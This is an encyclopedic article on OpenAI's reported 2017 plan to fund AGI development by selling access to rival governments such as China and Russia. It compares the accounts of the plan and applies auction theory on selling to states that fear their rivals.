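# Proposals to fund AI compute by selling access to advanced AI to states

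## Why OpenAI needed outside money by 2017

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need very large sums for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. They usually raise the money from investors and paying customers, but several times since 2017 they have also considered asking governments to pay in return for access to the most capable systems. The best-documented case is OpenAI, the American laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In 2017 its leaders discussed what insiders called the "countries plan", a scheme to collect money from world powers including China and Russia, though OpenAI denies that anyone took it seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*. The plan would have sold artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still-unbuilt form of AI that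 matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI then had about 55 employees and 600 graphics chips, and its founders had recently concluded that the work ahead would cost billions.

### The billion dollars that did not arrive

Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. Much of what the public knows about its early finances comes from emails and notes that surfaced after Musk sued the company in 2024. They date from the period they describe, but OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, chose many of them for publication.

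Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In a November 2015 email, he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI announced the $1 billion but received far less. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) put the nonprofit's total at under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. Musk's lawsuit put his contribution at $38 million (Seetharaman, Stempel and Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk’s lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO*).

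Those totals run up to 2024, and OpenAI had probably received much less by the end of 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes on a conversation that autumn. According to the notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash after expecting to be one donor among several. If that share is right and Musk gave no more than $45 million, OpenAI received at most about $64 million in cash during its first two years.

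### Why compute became the constraint

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, learns by adjusting many internal numbers over a long run of examples or practice games. The arithmetic suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. For years, a laboratory with many GPUs could run many experiments side by side but could not make one large experiment finish much sooner. Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, explained to Musk how this had changed in a June 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Engineers had learned to join hundreds of chips on a single experiment, so a run a hundred times larger than one machine could manage took about the same time. Sutskever credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Before this change, a university group could compete with Google, whose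 only advantage was running more experiments, but the smallest cluster that could compete had since grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

OpenAI was learning this firsthand from Dota 2, an online battle game between two teams of five. Its program learned by self-play, which means it played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. Running it on more machines gave it more practice. Each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. In August 2017 the program beat the world's best players one against one, and Musk wrote that night that the win was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

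In July, Sutskever had proposed a budget based on this argument. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. A nonprofit could afford that, but hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, and Sutskever thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He argued that breakthroughs had always come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, so faster hardware widened the range of what they could discover. He compared computers to a particle accelerator, which physicists need but which does not supply their ideas, and admitted that several key ideas were still missing.

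The $10 billion was a guess. In the same email, Sutskever wrongly expected robotics to be completely solved within three years and OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) by the end of August. The estimate also looks low in hindsight. Seetharaman and colleagues report that a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had spent more than $100 billion on its partnership with OpenAI. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said it had concluded in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars per year, but Sutskever wrote at the time that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total.

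In his notes from November 2017, as OpenAI published them, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money would not have sped up the work at that point. The founders lacked a believable source of money for the years after 2018. Even the $150 million was more than double the cash that OpenAI had probably received since its founding.

### The routes on the table

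A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so its backers have to donate their money, and the founders doubted that anyone would donate billions. Musk was even more doubtful. According to Brockman's record of their autumn conversation, Musk said he had courted Bill Gates without result and predicted that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". By the end of January 2018, Brockman reported that the people OpenAI had approached showed some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

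The founders seriously considered forming a for-profit company, preferably a benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also binds itself to a public purpose. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were considering raising $200 million to $1 billion in a first round, partly because they expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million. They also discussed merging with Cerebras, a startup designing unusually large AI chips, in the hope that exclusive use of its hardware would put OpenAI ahead of Google. Musk later pressed for a merger with Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have brought a budget of a billion dollars immediately and more each year. Most of OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever did not want OpenAI tied to one company's needs.

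Government money was the vaguest of the routes. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a newspaper article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and proposed three steps: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with two question marks in place of a date. He did not say which government. The list of options that Brockman and Sutskever ranked that November did not include a state. It put a benefit corporation first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something of their own third.

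By then the for-profit plan had broken down over control. Musk and the others agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit should come next, but Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the chief executive post and initial control of the company, which he said "will change quickly" as the board grew. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure left him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over, and refused to fund OpenAI further until they committed to staying or to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld money during the negotiations, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. Musk left the board in February 2018. He claims that Altman and Brockman manipulated a donor into paying for a charity and then enriched themselves from it. A jury rejected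 his lawsuit in May 2026, but only because he had sued too late. The verdict form shows that jurors never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Altman's approach to US intelligence

According to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, summarised in Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026), Altman told US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and he asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete. When officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." An official who investigated the claim found no sign of such a programme and concluded that Altman was using it as a "sales pitch". Kanchwala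 gives no reply from Altman to this account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* notes, of the investigation as a whole, that Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events it describes.

The judgement about motive comes from one official, and failing to find a secret programme does not prove that none existed. China did have a public plan to lead in AI for farming and manufacturing as well as for security and surveillance. The plan dates from the same summer and was described in the article that Musk forwarded. But it was a national industrial plan, not a crash programme to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that Beijing's strategy still put long-term development first, and that the supposed race was a misleading story told mainly by Americans.

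Whatever Altman believed, his argument was that a government should pay because a rival was about to develop advanced AI first. The same argument could in principle be made to any government, including China's, with the United States as the rival.

### What a state could buy

"Access" can cover four different things, and they differ most in how much the seller can take back.

The loosest arrangement is use over the internet. The model stays on the developer's computers, and officials of the buying state send it requests and receive answers. The developer can end this almost at once by closing the account. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, a rival laboratory, briefly had to disable two of its models after the US Commerce Department imposed export controls (rules that require official permission to supply a technology abroad), according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes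 during talks with US officials* (2026). A cut-off stops only future use, so the buyer keeps every answer already received, including any computer code or weapon design.

A state may prefer a copy that runs in a data centre on its own territory and under its laws, so that its data stay in the country and a foreign company finds it harder to switch the service off. The developer may still operate the system, hold the passwords and supply the updates, and it can withdraw all of these. But it cannot remove the data centre, and the host government could send in the police to seize the machines and whatever they store. The developer can therefore revoke this kind of access only as long as the host chooses to respect the contract.

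Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer. Handing them over is close to irreversible. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says that open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, can put dangerous tools beyond any company's power to monitor, restrict or recall. A private sale to one government gives fewer people the weights, but the seller has no more power over that buyer's copy or any copies the buyer makes. The seller can only refuse to supply the next version, which hurts the buyer when models improve quickly.

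The last kind is a claim on a future system, the only kind of access to AGI that OpenAI could have offered in 2017. The seller hands over nothing at first and can later fail to deliver, though it might then owe a refund, be sued or anger a state. On delivery, the claim becomes one of the other kinds. The wording of the contract would therefore determine how much control the developer kept, because the developer could cut off online use but not the use of weights it had handed over.

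The more easily a seller can withdraw access to its AI, the less that access is worth to a buyer who plans to depend on it. OpenAI had faced this problem as a buyer. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million over three years, provided that OpenAI helped promote Microsoft's products. Musk hated the condition and wanted no contract at all, so that Microsoft could "turn us off at any time" and OpenAI could leave just as freely. Altman pointed out that the research team wanted more certainty that the capacity would be there. Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement, and the revised terms let either side end the deal at any time. A laboratory might accept such terms for discounted computing, but a government that had paid billions for what it took to be a decisive technology would probably insist on firmer ones, which would give the seller less control.

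Most government software purchases have little to do with funding AGI. A ministry that buys a thousand subscriptions to an existing chatbot can test the product first and compare its price with a competitor's, and the chatbot will exist whether or not the ministry buys it. A state that buys access in order to fund development pays before there is anything to test. It bears the risk that the system never works, and its payment affects whether and how soon the system exists for anyone, including the state's rivals. The distinction is not sharp, since subscription income also pays for the next model, but a rough test is whether the developer could go ahead without the money. In 2017 OpenAI did not think it could, at least not beyond the next year or so. A state that paid it then would have been more like an investor than a customer, with a claim on the technology instead of shares.

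## The 2017 "countries plan" and the evidence for it

The public first heard of the countries plan in 2024, about seven years after OpenAI's leaders discussed it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave the fullest account in April 2026, in the New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic published their own accounts the same year. All three articles report that Greg Brockman wanted to raise money from rival great powers and that the idea horrified some colleagues. They differ on what the powers would have received, whether they would have had to outbid one another, and why OpenAI dropped the idea.

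### Hedley's presentation

The plan grew out of a proposal to prevent an arms race. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who had joined OpenAI from Google in 2016, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin date the hiring to the autumn of 2017 in their Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. In an early slide presentation, Hedley told the executives how OpenAI might help avert a "catastrophic" race, in which developers or states neglect safety because each fears that another will get there first.

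According to Farrow and Marantz, Hedley suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hagey and Jin describe nearly the same proposal, but in their version OpenAI would also act as a go-between for the companies and the US government, as a step towards international rules.

Hedley recalls that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and that he kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. The discussion went against Hedley, so his memory of it may be unfair to Brockman, but Brockman was certainly thinking about money. Musk had broken off the talks about a for-profit company on 20 September, and Brockman's notes from November deal with the next year's budget.

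Amodei, who became the plan's chief opponent, also believed that OpenAI needed far more compute, but he objected to this way of paying for it. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's summary of the Atlantic article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Brockman's counterproposal

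According to Hagey and Jin, Hedley's slides gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. He presumably meant the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

Farrow and Marantz describe something more aggressive. Drawing on several interviews and records from the time, they report that Brockman wanted OpenAI to make money from the rivalry between great powers, including China and Russia, with a bidding war as one possible method. Hedley thought the reasoning was roughly that this had worked for nuclear weapons and might work for AI. He also said the executives did not dispute that they were discussing a sale to Vladimir Putin of what might be the most destructive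 technology ever invented. Both remarks are Hedley's interpretation of what others were thinking, so they are weaker evidence of what Brockman proposed than the records are.

In his Atlantic article, the technology journalist Kevin Roose describes a different origin for the idea. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary, OpenAI's leaders first imagined an international consortium in which countries would develop AGI together, share the gains and manage the risks. Five people with knowledge of the matter told Roose that this later became a contest between states. Roose also names Sutskever as Brockman's partner.

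According to Roose's sources, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from any private company. They concluded that OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, a summary from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gives a starker version, in which the two men thought OpenAI might be forced to hand its technology to foreign leaders such as Xi Jinping and Putin, and wanted to profit first.

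Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had earlier raised the same premise, warning that the US government might one day have to take control of OpenAI, perhaps by nationalising it. But a US takeover would not have given AGI to China or Russia, so his warning gives no reason to sell to either country.

Altman's role in the plan is less clear. Brockman and Sutskever ran OpenAI from day to day in 2017, while Altman and Musk, who had other companies to lead, came in about once a week. The idea for the plan is not attributed to Altman in any of the accounts. That summer he had asked US intelligence officials for billions of dollars to keep up with an alleged Chinese AGI project, though he told Farrow and Marantz that he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. If both stories are true, OpenAI's leaders sought American money to compete with China and, within a few months,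 were discussing money from China.

### From the company meeting to the end of the plan

Hedley hoped the idea would fade, as outlandish brainstorming ideas usually do. But the executives grew more excited about it, according to several people involved and documents from the time. They presented it at a company meeting, where a junior researcher remembers thinking it was insane. 龙 reports that someone who heard the plan presented told Roose it sounded like a wild startup pitch whose last step was to have governments pay the bill.

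The executives also discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, whom Farrow and Marantz do not name. None of the accounts describes the plan going further outside the company. They contain no price, no draft contract and no meeting at which OpenAI made the offer to a government.

According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei thought selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and he considered quitting. In December 2017 he emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object. Farrow and Marantz report that several employees talked about leaving and that OpenAI then abandoned the plan, in the same month as the conversation with the donor. Hedley believes Altman was always more concerned about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers.

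Hedley was guessing at Altman's motive, but the threat to leave was serious for such a small organisation. OpenAI had also just dismissed between 10% and 20% of its staff, after Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed. Early in 2018 Altman and Amodei agreed that the employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Hagey and Jin attribute this to the dismissals, not to the countries plan, but it left the two men promoting a divisive idea with little goodwill from staff.

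Roose explains the end of the plan differently. 龙 and 聯合新聞網 report that OpenAI shelved it because Microsoft provided funding. Microsoft was negotiating its first billion-dollar investment in the spring of 2019, more than a year after Amodei's email, so the two explanations cannot describe the same moment. Perhaps the executives stopped promoting the plan when staff rebelled, around the end of 2017, and Microsoft's money later removed any reason to revive it. This would also fit Hagey and Jin's remark that people at OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly.

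### The accounts side by side

The earliest public account of the plan dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that several people had described it to him. As he had heard it, OpenAI's leaders meant to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI only in 2023, so his account of 2017 is second-hand, but it shows that the story was circulating among people around OpenAI well before the articles of 2026.

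| Account | Sources | Documents | Buyers and offer | Auction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, podcast interview, June 2024 | Several unnamed people; no first-hand knowledge | None cited | AGI, for the United States, China and Russia | Yes, a bidding war |
| Hagey and Jin, Wall Street Journal, 2026, in To Vima | Current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic; people close to their leaders | None cited for the plan | AGI, for the nuclear powers on the Security Council | Not mentioned |
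| Farrow and Marantz, New Yorker, April 2026 | Hedley and Jack Clark by name; a junior researcher; several others | Records from the time, otherwise unidentified | World powers, including China and Russia; form of access unclear | "Perhaps" a bidding war |
| Roose, The Atlantic, September 2026, as summarised by 龙 | Five people with knowledge of the plan | Amodei's email of December 2017 | Rights to future AGI, for the United States and other great powers | Yes |
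| OpenAI and Brockman, in replies to reporters | The company and Brockman himself | None cited | Cooperation between nations, with no sale | Denied |

The most clearly dated evidence comes from Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, and obtained unpublished emails and chat messages, according to 量子位. Amodei's email is the only document about the plan whose author, recipients and month are now publicly known. In it, Amodei wrote that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. So at least one senior colleague saw the proposal at the time as more than a scheme for peaceful cooperation, and told the people said to have devised it.

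But the email is an opponent's description of the plan. A proposer's own words would be stronger evidence, and the accounts contain few of them. The closest is Brockman's answer about the Security Council, which Hagey and Jin report without quotation marks or saying who remembered it.

### An auction or a sale to five powers

An ordinary auction has one winner, so auctioning AGI would have given a single government a technology that its rivals lacked. Selling it to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have roughly preserved the balance of power among them, but would have excluded most of the world, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons but no permanent seat.

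Brockman's reported reason for choosing the Security Council powers makes sense only for the sale to all five, since nobody could expect to preserve the world order by selling AGI only to the nuclear power that paid most. If Hagey and Jin reported his answer accurately, Brockman was not thinking of an exclusive auction when he gave it.

Clark, a colleague of Amodei's who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman's goal was "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to contribute. Each state would pay for fear of being left out while its rivals took part, and OpenAI would collect from all of them, so this account does not describe an auction with one winner either. Even so, a listener might well call the pitch a bidding war, because it relied on rivalry.

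Roose's sources are harder to fit into this reading. As 龙 summarises them, five people described an auction among governments for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Other summaries describe the offer differently. 量子位 describes states paying to compete for priority in using the AGI, while IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) refers simply to access. An exclusive right would shut out the losing bidders, priority would let them in later, and "access" might mean anything from answers over the internet to a copy of the model weights.

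The idea may also have changed as people discussed it. In Roose's account, it began as a consortium and became a contest, and a sale to five powers would be something between the two. Employees who heard about it in different weeks could then honestly remember different plans. It is also quite possible that Brockman and Sutskever never settled the terms. OpenAI had no AGI to deliver, and its leaders seem to have dropped the idea before any buyer could ask what it would get.

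### What OpenAI and Brockman deny

Brockman says he never seriously entertained auctioning AI models to governments. This is Farrow and Marantz's paraphrase, so little can be concluded from its exact wording. As worded, though, the denial does not rule out that he entertained an auction without being serious, and it does not cover a sale on equal terms to five powers, which Hagey and Jin say he proposed.

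An OpenAI spokesperson told Farrow and Marantz that people had discussed, at a high level, what might encourage nations to cooperate, "something akin to an International Space Station for AI". The spokesperson called it "utterly ridiculous" to describe the discussions as anything more. According to 龙, a spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international cooperative project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

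OpenAI's account partly agrees with its critics'. Roose also reports that the idea began as an international consortium, and Hagey and Jin also call the discussion brief. But OpenAI says the talk never went beyond cooperation, while its former employees say it moved on to taking money from rival states in return for AGI.

The former employees' account is more convincing. Amodei's email is hard to explain if nobody had raised a sale. So is the talk of resignations, since few people would leave a laboratory over a vague hope that nations might work together. It is easier to believe that the discussion was never "serious" in Brockman's sense. The executives went beyond idle talk by putting the idea to the staff and a donor, but they dropped it quickly and do not seem to have approached any buyers.

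### The witnesses and their interests

Two of the plan's main critics, Amodei and Clark, were among the seven people who announced in December 2020 that they were leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic, a competitor. Amodei is its chief executive, and Farrow and Marantz report that Clark still works there. Anthropic presents itself as the safer company, and Hagey and Jin report that staff there call this a "healthy alternative" brand strategy. A story in which OpenAI's leaders nearly sold AGI to Putin helps Anthropic present itself this way.

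The two companies were also quarrelling openly when the articles appeared. Early in 2026, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to colleagues after it accepted classified work from the Pentagon during Anthropic's dispute with the military. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees regard Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, as hypocrites who want power. Anyone from either company who talks to a reporter about 2017 therefore has a reason to tell the story in a way that suits their side.

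This is not enough to dismiss the evidence. Amodei wrote his email three years before Anthropic existed, when he had no rival company to promote and was risking his standing with his employers. Roose, who set out to write a neutral account, told CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that he considers Amodei's fear of AI falling into the wrong hands genuine and long-standing, not a marketing stunt. Even if Amodei was sincere, he could still have exaggerated the plan, especially since he wrote the email to stop it.

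Hedley is the only person who describes the presentation and its reception under his own name, and he did not help found Anthropic. But Amodei hired him, and Brockman's idea displaced Hedley's own proposal. Hedley has also campaigned against OpenAI since he left, and in 2025 he helped lead a public appeal against its plan to become a more conventional company.

The accounts are probably not fully independent. OpenAI was so small in 2017 that only a few people can have known the plan well, and the same people may have talked to several reporters. Farrow and Marantz describe more than 200 pages of material connected with Amodei, including his private notes and internal emails, that colleagues had passed around Silicon Valley. If the email that Roose obtained comes from that collection, both articles rely partly on Amodei's files. Aschenbrenner's informants may also have spoken to the journalists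 later.

Farrow and Marantz disclosed ties to both companies. OpenAI has a licensing agreement with the New Yorker's owner, and both writers belong to a class action accusing Anthropic of training its models on their books without permission. These ties give them no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's account.

### What Musk's lawsuit adds

The emails published because of Musk's lawsuit contain no proposal to sell AGI to rival states. The closest thing is the "government project" in Brockman's July 2017 message to Musk. This shows that Brockman was thinking about a role for government before Hedley arrived, so the presentation may have prompted him to raise an idea he already had. But the message does not mention China or Russia as buyers.

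Brockman and Sutskever's November 2017 ranking of options does not include money from states, though they were supposedly promoting the countries plan at about that time. The omission gives OpenAI's denial some support, because people list the options they take seriously, but the support is not strong. The ranking mainly concerned what kind of organisation OpenAI should be and whether the two men should stay, and a benefit corporation or a nonprofit could have taken a government's money. They may also have taken up the plan only after they wrote the list, since Amodei's objection dates from December.

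The trial did not settle the question. Musk did not need the countries plan to argue his case. The jury decided only that he had sued too late and made no finding about how OpenAI had tried to raise money in 2017.

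## How a seller can profit from rivalry between states

A government may pay a great deal to keep something away from a rival, even if it has little use for the thing itself. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) examines how a seller could exploit this. It models the owner of a single object whose sale to one buyer would harm the others. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the sale. The paper's main example is Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up, but the model also fits companies competing for a patent. Applying it to the countries plan is an interpretation, since the paper does not discuss AI and no evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI used it. Even so, the model helps to show how much a seller could earn from buyers' fear of their rivals, and what it would need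 to collect that money.

### What each state would pay

Let v_i be state i's gain from having the object, and h_ij the harm to state j if state i gets it. The harm depends on both states, since China might mind an American AGI far more than a Russian one. Let H_j be the largest h_ij over all of state j's rivals i. All these amounts are measured relative to the case where the seller keeps the object and nobody pays.

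The seller announces its rules, and each state then decides whether to take part. A state that stays out pays nothing, and the seller cannot force the object on it, but the state is still affected by who else gets the object. The seller can therefore threaten each state separately. If state j alone refuses to take part, the seller will supply the rival that would harm j most, and j will lose H_j. State j should be willing to pay up to H_j to avoid this.

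Suppose that every state takes part and the seller keeps the object. Each state escapes its worst outcome and pays for the relief, so the seller collects money from all of them and hands over nothing:

Revenue from keeping the object = H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n

If the seller supplies state i instead, that state will pay v_i + H_i, because it gains the object and also escapes its worst outcome. Every other state j now suffers h_ij, so it will pay only the difference between that and its worst outcome, H_j − h_ij. Adding up the payments gives:

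Revenue from selling to state i = v_i + (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n) − (the sum of h_ij over every other state j)

The sum of the worst harms appears in both formulas, so selling the object pays better than keeping it only if the buyer's gain, v_i, exceeds the total harm to the others from the buyer having it. A seller that cares only about money will therefore keep a very harmful object.

Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other scheme earns the seller more if states are free to refuse it and know one another's gains and losses. In their version, the seller asks each state for slightly less than these maximum payments and sets rules for when several states refuse. Each state then does better by taking part, whatever the others do.

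### An example with three states

These invented numbers show how the scheme works:

| State | Gain from having the object | Harm if the US has it | Harm if China has it | Harm if Russia has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | – | 20 | 12 |
| China | 8 | 15 | – | 5 |
| Russia | 4 | 10 | 6 | – |

The United States most fears a sale to China, while China and Russia both most fear a sale to the United States. Their worst harms are 20, 15 and 10, so the seller can earn 45 by keeping the object. It earns less from any sale:

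| Seller's choice | US pays | China pays | Russia pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the object | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Sell to the US | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Sell to China | 0 | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Sell to Russia | 8 | 10 | 14 | 32 |

Russia gains least from the object but is the most profitable buyer, because the other two states are harmed least when Russia has it (17, compared with 25 when the United States has it and 26 when China does). The United States and China together pay 18 only to avoid a worse outcome.

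Whatever the seller does, each state ends up as badly off as if its worst fear had come true. The United States loses 20 whether it pays 20 to keep the object off the market, pays 30 for an object worth 10, or pays 8 and then suffers a harm of 12 from Russia. *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities* (Kodritsch, 2011) describes this as exploiting the buyers' "worst fears". All three states would have been better off if the seller had never appeared.

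A seller can collect less money from frightened rivals if it offers a safer form of access. Jehiel and colleagues treat the harms as fixed and assume that a contract cannot reliably limit what the buyer does afterwards. This is reasonable for missiles or model weights, but a developer that supplies AI over the internet can restrict its use, which gives rivals less to fear. If every harm in the example were a quarter as large, keeping the object would earn the seller only 11.25, so its best choice would be an ordinary sale to the United States for 15.

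The model also assumes that the object does no harm while the seller has it. A company that owned the world's only AGI might frighten every government, and states might then pay less to leave the AGI with the company.

### Why a bidding war raises less

Several accounts of the countries plan mention a bidding war, a cruder way of selling. In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. The United States would bid up to 30 to beat China, because it would gain 10 and avoid a harm of 20. China would drop out at 23, so the United States would win at about that price. The seller would get roughly half of the 45 it could earn by threatening all three states and keeping the object.

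Bids in such an auction are also hard to predict, because the amount a state will pay depends on which rival it expects to win otherwise. The United States would pay 30 to beat China but only 22 to beat Russia. A state may even do better by staying away, because its presence can frighten another bidder into bidding high. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows how this can happen and illustrates it with the fight over Perrier, the mineral water company. The French food group BSN feared that Italy's Agnelli group would win, so it sold its shares to Nestlé, a rival it feared less, and Nestlé gained control.

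In the three-state example, an American victory harms China by 15 whether or not China bids. If China stays out, the United States has to outbid only Russia, which drops out at 14. China is therefore no worse off, but the seller earns 9 less. To have this effect, a bidder has to commit to staying out, for example by letting a deposit deadline pass or enacting a law against paying.

A state may also decline to bid in the hope that another state will pay to keep the object from a shared rival. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) describes a similar case, in which two companies want to keep a third out of their market. Suppose that Russia would pay 4 for the object, while the United States and China have no use for it but would each lose 10 if Russia got it. Either could shut Russia out by bidding slightly more than 4,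 but each would prefer the other to do it. As a result, at least one of them will sometimes stay out of the auction.

Under the 1996 scheme, each state knows that if it refuses to take part, the seller will supply Russia. The United States and China therefore pay 10 each, and the seller collects 20. If the seller can charge only the winner, it collects at most 10.

### Selling access to everyone

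A developer can let many states use the same AI, unlike a missile, which can go to only one buyer. This fits the reported idea of selling to all five permanent members of the Security Council. It also fits Clark's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone makes it than if no one does. PC Gamer quotes Clark as adding that the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

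A simple case has two states. Access costs 3. A state gains 5 if it alone has access and loses 5 if only its rival does. If both have access, the advantages cancel out. Each cell gives the American result first and the Chinese result second:

| | China pays | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| US pays | −3, −3 | +2, −5 |
| US refuses | −5, +2 | 0, 0 |

Paying is better for the United States whatever China does. If China pays, the United States loses 3 by paying too and 5 by refusing. If China refuses, the United States gains 2 by paying and nothing by refusing. China faces the same choice, so both states pay, and each ends up 3 worse off than if both had refused. The seller collects 6, and could collect almost 10 by charging each state just under 5.

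The trap works only if the price is lower than both the gain from sole access and the loss from exclusion. Suppose that sole access is worth only 2, perhaps because a state wants AGI mainly for defence. A state that expects its rival to pay should still pay, but one that expects its rival to refuse would lose 1 by paying, so it should refuse. Mutual refusal would then be stable as long as each state trusted the other to keep refusing. To profit, the seller would have to make the states fear that their rivals would pay.

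*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI (the most capable models of the time) is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If mutual restraint is also the rational choice in buying access, the two states are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and a seller cannot count on either to pay.

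The numbers also depend on AGI being worth nothing to a state whose rival has it too. That may be true of a weapon, but a system that improved medicine or raised economic output would benefit both states. If shared access were worth 4 to each, both would pay 3 and come out ahead by 1. OpenAI's account of countries cooperating on something like a space station relies on such benefits, while Clark's description relies mainly on fear of exclusion. A sale to five powers could have involved both, and whether the buyers were partners or victims would have depended on the balance between them.

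### Whether states would believe the threats

In the auction model, the seller's income depends on threats it may not want to carry out. In the three-state example, suppose Russia refuses to pay its 10. The rules then require a sale to the United States, which would bring in 30. But the seller could keep the object and still collect 20 from the United States and 15 from China. Punishing Russia would therefore cost the seller 5, and if Russia realised this, it would not pay.

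The threat against the United States is stronger, at least in theory. If Washington refused, China would pay 13 for the object, more than the 11 that China and Russia together would pay to keep it off the market. But Washington would offer up to 20 to stop the sale at the last moment, which would tempt the seller to reopen talks. A government that expected this would have less reason to pay when first asked. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to its announced rules and acknowledge that the results change if it cannot.

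OpenAI would have found it hard to make a credible commitment. It would have had to convince the US government that an American nonprofit would give AGI to China as a punishment, even though its own employees were ready to resign over the idea.

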